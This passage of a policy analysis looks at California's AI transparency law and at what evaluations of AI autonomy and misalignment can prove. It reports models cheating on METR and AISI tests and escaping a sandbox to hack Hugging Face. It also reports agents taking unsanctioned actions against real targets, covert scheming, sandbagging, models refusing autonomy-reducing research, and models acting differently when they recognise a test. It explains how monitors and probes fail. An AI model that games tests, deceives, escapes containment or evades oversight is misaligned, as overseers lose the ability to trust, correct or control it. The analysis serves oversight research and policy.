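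State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, used the report to expand SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill as building on the group's "trust, but verify" approach. The Legislature later removed the bill's clearest means of verification, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener still thought the law would make a good national standard, though he predicted that audits might return under California's next governor.

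### The argument that transparency is insufficient

ARI rejects SB 53 as a national standard and quotes the same working group to support its position. The group also wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. It concluded that independent verification was necessary.

Verification wouldn't address ARI's other main objection, that the law doesn't require a developer's commitments to be any good. ARI argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The definition of a framework gives the state some basis for objecting to a company that has no protocols at all, but not to one whose protocols are bad, as the 20-task test shows. ARI adds that a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk has no duty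 to mitigate it. The statute itself imposes no such duty, but a company that promised mitigation in its framework would be bound by that promise.

ARI also objects that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires only that the company publish the change and justify it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Published policies make such changes easier for outsiders to notice.

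Legislators can set a standard without prescribing a fixed test. Both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used a reasonableness standard, which can become more demanding as the science improves. In 2027, the Attorney General could argue that testing a model on 20 tasks was unreasonable if other developers were using thousands, even if the law didn't specify a number. But developers wouldn't know in advance how much testing was enough, and courts would have to choose between experts who disagree.

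The science of loss of control is immature, which is a good reason not to require one particular test but a much weaker reason to accept any test. Even without a mature science of misalignment, it is clear that a test of 20 tasks will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in 2% of tasks. A reasonableness standard could exclude the worst tests even while experts disagree about the best one.

OpenAI has asked California to require more than disclosure. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A month later, the company proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. It had lobbied against the law the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its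 own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring avoids some of the problems with tests because developers observe what a model does while they are working with it and don't have to predict how it will behave later.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in the same article that the cost of these requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. His concern is serious if the new duties apply to every frontier developer, but much less so if they apply only to large frontier developers, as the framework duty does.

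California could also ask for better disclosure without judging the tests. For example, it could require each developer to state how often a model that misbehaves at a given rate would pass its test. The developer with the 20-task test would then have to disclose that a model that tries to escape in one out of ten blocked tasks would pass 39% of the time.

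## What tests of autonomy and misalignment can show

Testers give a model hard tasks to see whether it could escape human control, and chances to misbehave to see whether it would try.

### Long tasks and automated research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

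An escape would probably require many steps without human help, so a model with a short horizon is unlikely to manage one. METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The dangers it considered were automated AI research, which could produce more capable models with little human oversight, and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside its developer's control.

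The method broke down in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
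|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

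METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers because the independent measurement had failed.

Other testers have the same problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some runs of AISI's hacking tests. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores, but this takes time and only works if the reviewers notice the cheating.

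### Components of self-replication

AISI tests for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks based on steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI reports that on 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

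Those models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. A model would also have to complete the steps in sequence. If it needed four independent steps and succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts:

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13

To replicate, a model would also have to remain undetected. Some RepliBench tasks use simulated versions of services such as payment processors, which may be easier to deal with than the real ones. AISI therefore concludes that a model that can't perform the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that one that can perform them all might still fail to combine them. The published figures are more than a year old, so they are little help in judging whether a model released in December 2026 could replicate.

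A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one model for its hacking tests, and the model's performance rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor, but it hadn't detected any model doing so unprompted during its tests.

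AISI tried to detect sandbagging with a monitor, which reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, perhaps because models make more honest mistakes on such tasks.

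### Scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated environments, used to measure covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

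In one environment, a model privately answers a survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The researchers check whether the model changes its answers in the copy.

OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, and o4-mini in 8.7%. Researchers then trained both models to read and apply rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%, though rare, serious failures remained. In a separate test with conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests used different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, but a developer that saw only the thirtyfold reduction would probably have been too optimistic about the training.

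Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, but testers can automate much of the work with Petri, a tool in which one model plays the users and simulates the computer systems for the model being tested. The first model can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A model opposed to the research could have deliberately done it badly. Each model was meant to believe that it was a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, the amount of human involvement, and whether the work would change the model being tested or another model.

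Researchers found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run they reviewed by hand was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often openly refused research tasks, for instance when the research would have reduced a model's autonomy. The researchers note that their scenarios could have missed sabotage that happens only when a model is highly confident nobody would catch it, or when something else triggers it.

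### AISI's 122 runs

Testers can also learn about propensity from a test of something else. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The numbers of runs for each model imply these rates:

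| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

These percentages are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents treated the scenario as fictional.

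Still, the result shows that agents can behave this way without being asked to, since AISI had told none of them to deceive people. Faulty instructions don't explain all of the behaviour either, because some agents went beyond the task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. A test designed to measure only capability would have recorded whether these agents solved the task, but not how.

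### Reading a model's reasoning

Behaviour alone may not reveal why a model did something, so testers also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. This can show whether an action was a mistake or a deliberate choice. In AISI's study of cheating, some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

But a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the models in that study often cheated without writing anything about it. When asked afterwards, they didn't consistently admit to the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

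### The limit on what clean results can prove

In the earlier calculation, a model that tries to escape in 0.1% of blocked tasks had about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent runs without a single attempt. A developer that sees no attempts in 3,000 runs therefore can't rule out a true rate of about 0.1%. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. For a model with 10 million uses, it still allows 10,000 failures:

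10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

The true number of failures could be zero, but 3,000 clean runs are too few to distinguish zero from 10,000. A developer would need about 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses.

Those runs also have to be independent, and many aren't. A developer might run each of 30 scenarios 100 times. If each scenario either triggers the behaviour every time or never does, the 3,000 runs give no more information than 30 would, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios that trigger the behaviour is 9.5%. Separate runs can also influence one another. In AISI's hacking test, some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

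Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't cause egregious harm and average behaviour is what matters, from high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can. An agent that wrongly reports that a task is finished once in every thousand uses is a nuisance, but one that copies itself beyond its developer's control at the same rate could cause egregious harm even if it behaves well on average.

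The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Three thousand runs in simulated offices provide no statistical guarantee about a model that administers real servers, unless the model behaves the same way in both settings.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the results may not show how the model behaves in use. In the Apollo and OpenAI study's tests for misalignment, the share of runs in which a model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. OpenAI said in a March 2026 follow-up that the rise occurred in a part of o3's training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training and without any practice on the alignment tests.

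OpenAI thinks reasoning about who is checking their work, and how, may help models earn high rewards in training. If so, developers could unintentionally produce evaluation awareness by training more capable models.

Newer models are also better at recognising tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. However, a model that can recognise a test when prompted may not do so during ordinary work.

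The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added such statements. Anthropic got a similar result by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only "in some cases".

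Other results are weaker or point the other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), cites work in which adding or removing awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. It took fewer covert actions in those samples, but differences between the test environments explained this. Li and colleagues point out that a model might even behave worse in a test because it believes its actions there have no consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate.

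Awareness can make a clean result meaningless. Suppose Model B from the earlier examples tries to escape in 2% of real blocked tasks, but never when it recognises a test. The developer runs 3,000 tests:

| Share of tests that Model B recognises | Tests that it doesn't recognise | Chance of seeing no escape attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 150 | 5% |
| 99% | 30 | 55% |
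| 100% | 0 | 100% |

If Model B recognises every test, the developer will calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate when the true rate is 20 times that. But a large set of tests can still reveal the problem if the model misses some of them. Even if Model B recognises 95% of the tests, the developer will probably see at least one escape attempt in the other 150. This assumes that the unrecognised tests are as likely to prompt an attempt as real tasks are. If Model B recognises precisely the tests in which escape is easiest, the developer is less likely to see an attempt.

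### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues rebuilt Petri's simulated environment to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, including its tools and handling of long conversations. They then tested whether Claude models could tell transcripts of ordinary coding tasks in this environment from real use. The most accurate model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

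The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests because the task itself was suspicious. Few real users ask a model to help retrain itself to be less resistant to shutdown, so even a realistic computer system can't fully disguise the test. If developers later give models such work for real, the models may be just as suspicious then, which would make the tests better guides to real behaviour.

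Realistic tests also take a lot of work to build, and a model can reject a scenario as fake for bad reasons. Hobbhahn recalls a scenario about a successor to o4-mini that the model rejected because it confidently predicted that the next model would be GPT-5. The testers had to change the scenario to fit this false prediction.

Testers could instead discard runs in which the model mentions being tested, but this would miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. When AISI asked models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Donnelly and colleagues report that the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the models were becoming less aware of tests.

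Researchers have therefore looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it is aware of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but their readings were almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. The probes may have detected awareness that the model didn't mention, or features of the prompts that had no effect on its behaviour.

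To find out which methods work, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues made this recognition visible by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on fictional documents about AI models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Then they trained it to keep the symbol but stop writing about evaluation in its reasoning. They used the symbol to label each answer and tested three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, none of which reliably predicted the label.

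The result is discouraging because the model relied on obvious clues, such as multiple-choice questions. However, it almost never produced the symbol in agent tests, which matter most for loss of control. The experiment therefore shows that the methods fail on quiz-like tests, but not how well they would work on simulated escapes.

Training a model to stop thinking about tests could make the problem worse. In one environment, o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of samples after its capability training, but in 2.7% by the time of release. Over the same period, its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its bad reasons.

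A developer can also monitor real use, which avoids the question of whether a test resembles it. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent. But monitoring can reveal a dangerous propensity only after the model has real access, and a model may rarely have a good opportunity to escape.

For now, some test results are too uncertain to use. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

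### Arguing from incapability or from good propensities

A developer can turn this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) expects developers to argue first that their models are incapable of catastrophe, then that control measures would stop them, and finally that they are trustworthy. Arguments from incapability and from good propensities need different evidence:

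| | Incapability | Good propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model couldn't escape even if it tried | The model could escape but won't try |
| Main evidence | Failure at abilities that an escape requires | Good behaviour in varied and realistic situations |
| What could undermine it | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, or a route to escape that the testers overlooked | Evaluation awareness, rare triggers, or later changes to the model |

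As long as a model is incapable of causing a loss of control, that incapability is the better argument that it is safe. The argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, and testers can check it by trying hard to disprove it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described such arguments as relatively well established, unlike the alternatives. METR still focused on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control from current models.

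According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), the argument weakens as models improve and probably fails for sufficiently advanced ones. The paper also predicts that arguments based on control measures will eventually fail, because human testers can't be confident they have tried every strategy available to a model as skilled as they are. Developers would then have to show that the model reliably behaves as intended.

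In the earlier example, Model A's provider could expect 0.1 escapes in a million blocked tasks, largely because just one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If a more capable version succeeds in one attempt in ten, the expected number rises to 100. To bring it back to 0.1, the provider would have to reduce attempts to one in a million blocked tasks. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million realistic runs with no attempts.

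Developers are unlikely to collect that many realistic runs, so an argument from good propensities needs other support, such as an understanding of how training shaped the model's goals. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concluded that developers couldn't yet rely mainly on such arguments because researchers didn't agree on how to make them strong, or whether that was possible. Researchers still haven't settled the question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment and notes that none of it has been through formal peer review.

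An argument that a model is safe because of its propensities must also stay true after release. It assumes that nobody fine-tunes the model in a way that changes those propensities, and that nobody steals or tampers with its weights. A developer that publishes the weights can't guarantee this. Light fine-tuning is less likely to undermine an argument that the model is incapable of causing harm, but better tools or a larger budget for running the model could still do so.

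METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was. OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer that fixes its model's bad tendencies could therefore present the same clean results as one whose model has only learned to hide them. METR thinks outsiders can't distinguish these cases with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

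## How developers decide that the risk is acceptable

Tests of autonomy and misalignment rarely show conclusively whether a model is safe, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. The EU Code and the state laws leave this decision largely to developers, who write the criteria into their own frameworks. Most of the published criteria for loss of control describe what a model can do, and few include a number.

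### The published criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately good at subterfuge and at pursuing goals autonomously. These conditions must together make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects systems to reach the threshold first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

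Anthropic recommends that every developer whose system reaches the threshold make "a strong argument" that the system won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument could rest on the model's limited abilities. Later it would probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk in a Risk Report every three to six months. It expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

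OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides loss of control into three tiers. A first-tier model completes complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow scenarios and with heavy prompting. A second-tier model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

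OpenAI's tiers have no numerical limits and no list of safeguards. OpenAI decides from all the evidence whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and withholds the model if it isn't. The upper tiers would be hard to test for, because a model that can evade detection might hide that ability from its testers. OpenAI partly addresses this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that it has.

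OpenAI also still uses its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which links safeguards against misalignment to hacking ability. This makes sense because a model that is good at hacking could break out of the systems meant to contain it.

xAI chose a numerical limit on behaviour. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the honesty test mentioned earlier. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

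METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written mainly to follow the EU Code. A model reaches the template's sabotage tier when it could cause any of five outcomes inside an AI company, such as defeating the monitoring or secretly making a successor misaligned. Before using such a model internally, the developer would have to monitor its chain of thought, restrict its permissions, search code and training data for sabotage, and have testers try to defeat these measures. METR doesn't offer the template as a model of good practice, and in a November 2025 revision it added that it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

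| Framework | What it measures | What triggers action | Type of trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Autonomy, subterfuge, access and reliance | Catastrophic sabotage becomes plausible | Capability and use | Risk Report; strong argument recommended |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Autonomy, deception, evasion of monitoring | Three tiers described in words | Capability | Overall judgement about safeguards and release |
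| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Hacking ability | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Capability | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use (wording disputed) |
| xAI, August 2025, as described by Gallagher | Lying on MASK | More than 50% | Propensity | No release |
| METR's template, August 2025 | Ability to sabotage an AI company | Any of five outcomes becomes possible | Capability | Listed safeguards before internal use |

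### What passing xAI's honesty limit establishes

A week after publishing its limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when models work as agents. If xAI meant to exempt coding models, it should have written the exemption into the framework before releasing one that exceeded the limit.

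xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. Passing by that margin establishes very little. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points in either direction, so a model that scored 49% might really lie slightly more than half the time. Even a much lower score wouldn't show whether the model would get around a permission barrier, or whether it could escape if it tried.

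The limit is at least easier for outsiders to check than vaguer criteria. Anyone could compare Grok Code Fast 1's published score with 50% and see that it was higher.

### Limits on ability and limits on behaviour

A developer that limits only one of the two factors can accept the more dangerous of two models. Suppose one developer rejects models that try to escape in more than 1% of blocked tasks, and another rejects models whose escape attempts succeed more than 1% of the time. The table shows how both limits apply to Model B, to the more capable version of Model A from the previous section, and to a third invented model.

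| | Model B | More capable Model A | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks in which it tries to escape | 2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.01% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Expected escapes in a million blocked tasks | 2 | 100 | 81 |
| Limit on attempts | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Limit on success | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

Model B fails to meet the limit on attempts, but the version of Model A that would escape 50 times as often meets it. The limit on success ranks the two models correctly, but Model B would meet it even if it tried to escape in every blocked task. The third model meets both limits and would still escape 81 times.

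A developer could avoid these errors by limiting expected escapes directly, but it would then need good estimates of both factors. Anthropic and OpenAI instead consider all the evidence together. That lets them notice a model like the third one, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have applied their criteria correctly.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

The frameworks are more specific about automated AI research, but they set the thresholds at very different levels.

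| Framework | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | The model completes half of the machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | A safety case, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation, before internal use |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model is worth as much as a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
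| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A more demanding strong argument, recommended for the whole industry |

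Anthropic gives an example of what it means by doubling. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, the total improvement would be ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an improvement of 81-fold:

(3 × 3)^2 = 81

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Even METR's lowest estimate of the model's time horizon exceeded the eight-hour threshold in METR's template. The estimate was very uncertain, but a cautious developer using the template would have prepared a safety case. Under Anthropic's threshold, the developer probably wouldn't have needed one, since METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

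Anthropic revised its threshold again in July 2026. Under the new version, if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady, the part of the threshold about doubling would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, but a company could depend heavily on AI models for research without crossing the threshold, as long as the models couldn't yet replace all its staff. That dependence matters for loss of control even when progress is steady, because it gives models more chances to sabotage the work.

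### The wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Midas Project's complaint depends on the row for models with "High" cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column describes the dangers, including that a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column, on safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

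OpenAI read the autonomy condition as applying to the safeguards too, while The Midas Project did not. OpenAI's reading has some support, since a safeguard normally responds to the danger described beside it, and the column's heading calls the safeguards "guidelines". But a separate table in the same document already covers long-range autonomy. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any of the main risk categories. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, its own requirement would add little. I think The Midas Project's reading is better, though the text is less clear than some of OpenAI's critics suggest.

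The disputed requirement concerns use inside the company, so OpenAI could have broken it before releasing the model to anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months and believed the results pointed to a low propensity for misalignment. However, the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards and couldn't prevent harm, and OpenAI admitted that it would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI had not met its own standard.

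Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no definitive test for this. It relied instead on proxies, including the TerminalBench benchmark and the judgement of its own experts. According to Nolan, the Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

The system card also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. This makes it harder to justify a confident denial that the model could have carried out an attack without direction, though it doesn't prove that it could have.

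OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but assumed that it did because it couldn't rule it out. It was less cautious about long-range autonomy, concluding that the model lacked this ability even though OpenAI had no robust test for it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

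No official ruling on the complaint appears to have been published. The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for internal use. A month later, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

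Clearer wording would have prevented this dispute, but it wouldn't have shown how good the safeguards had to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use. It criticizes the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, meaning how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

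### When a threshold becomes expensive

A developer that finds its model above a threshold may have to delay a valuable product. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote after the change that this requirement created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

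Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because the reports no longer depended on a doubtful yes-or-no answer.

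Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models that cross its AI research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic doesn't yet match their efforts to reduce risk. It may still pause in other cases. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

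Even if that argument is right about the world's total risk, it can leave a gap in the assessment of a single model, because a model's chance of escaping doesn't fall when a competitor's model is equally dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which requires its reports to describe the absolute level of risk even when the company justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but in such cases its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

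*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A developer can also avoid an unwelcome finding by deciding that a new assessment isn't necessary. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to do a new assessment when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then later said it had carried out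 additional ones.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, though Google hadn't confirmed it. Even without that inference, a rise of more than 50 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 looks like a material increase. The benchmark doesn't measure dangerous abilities, so the new version may have been no riskier, but Google had promised to assess whether it was.

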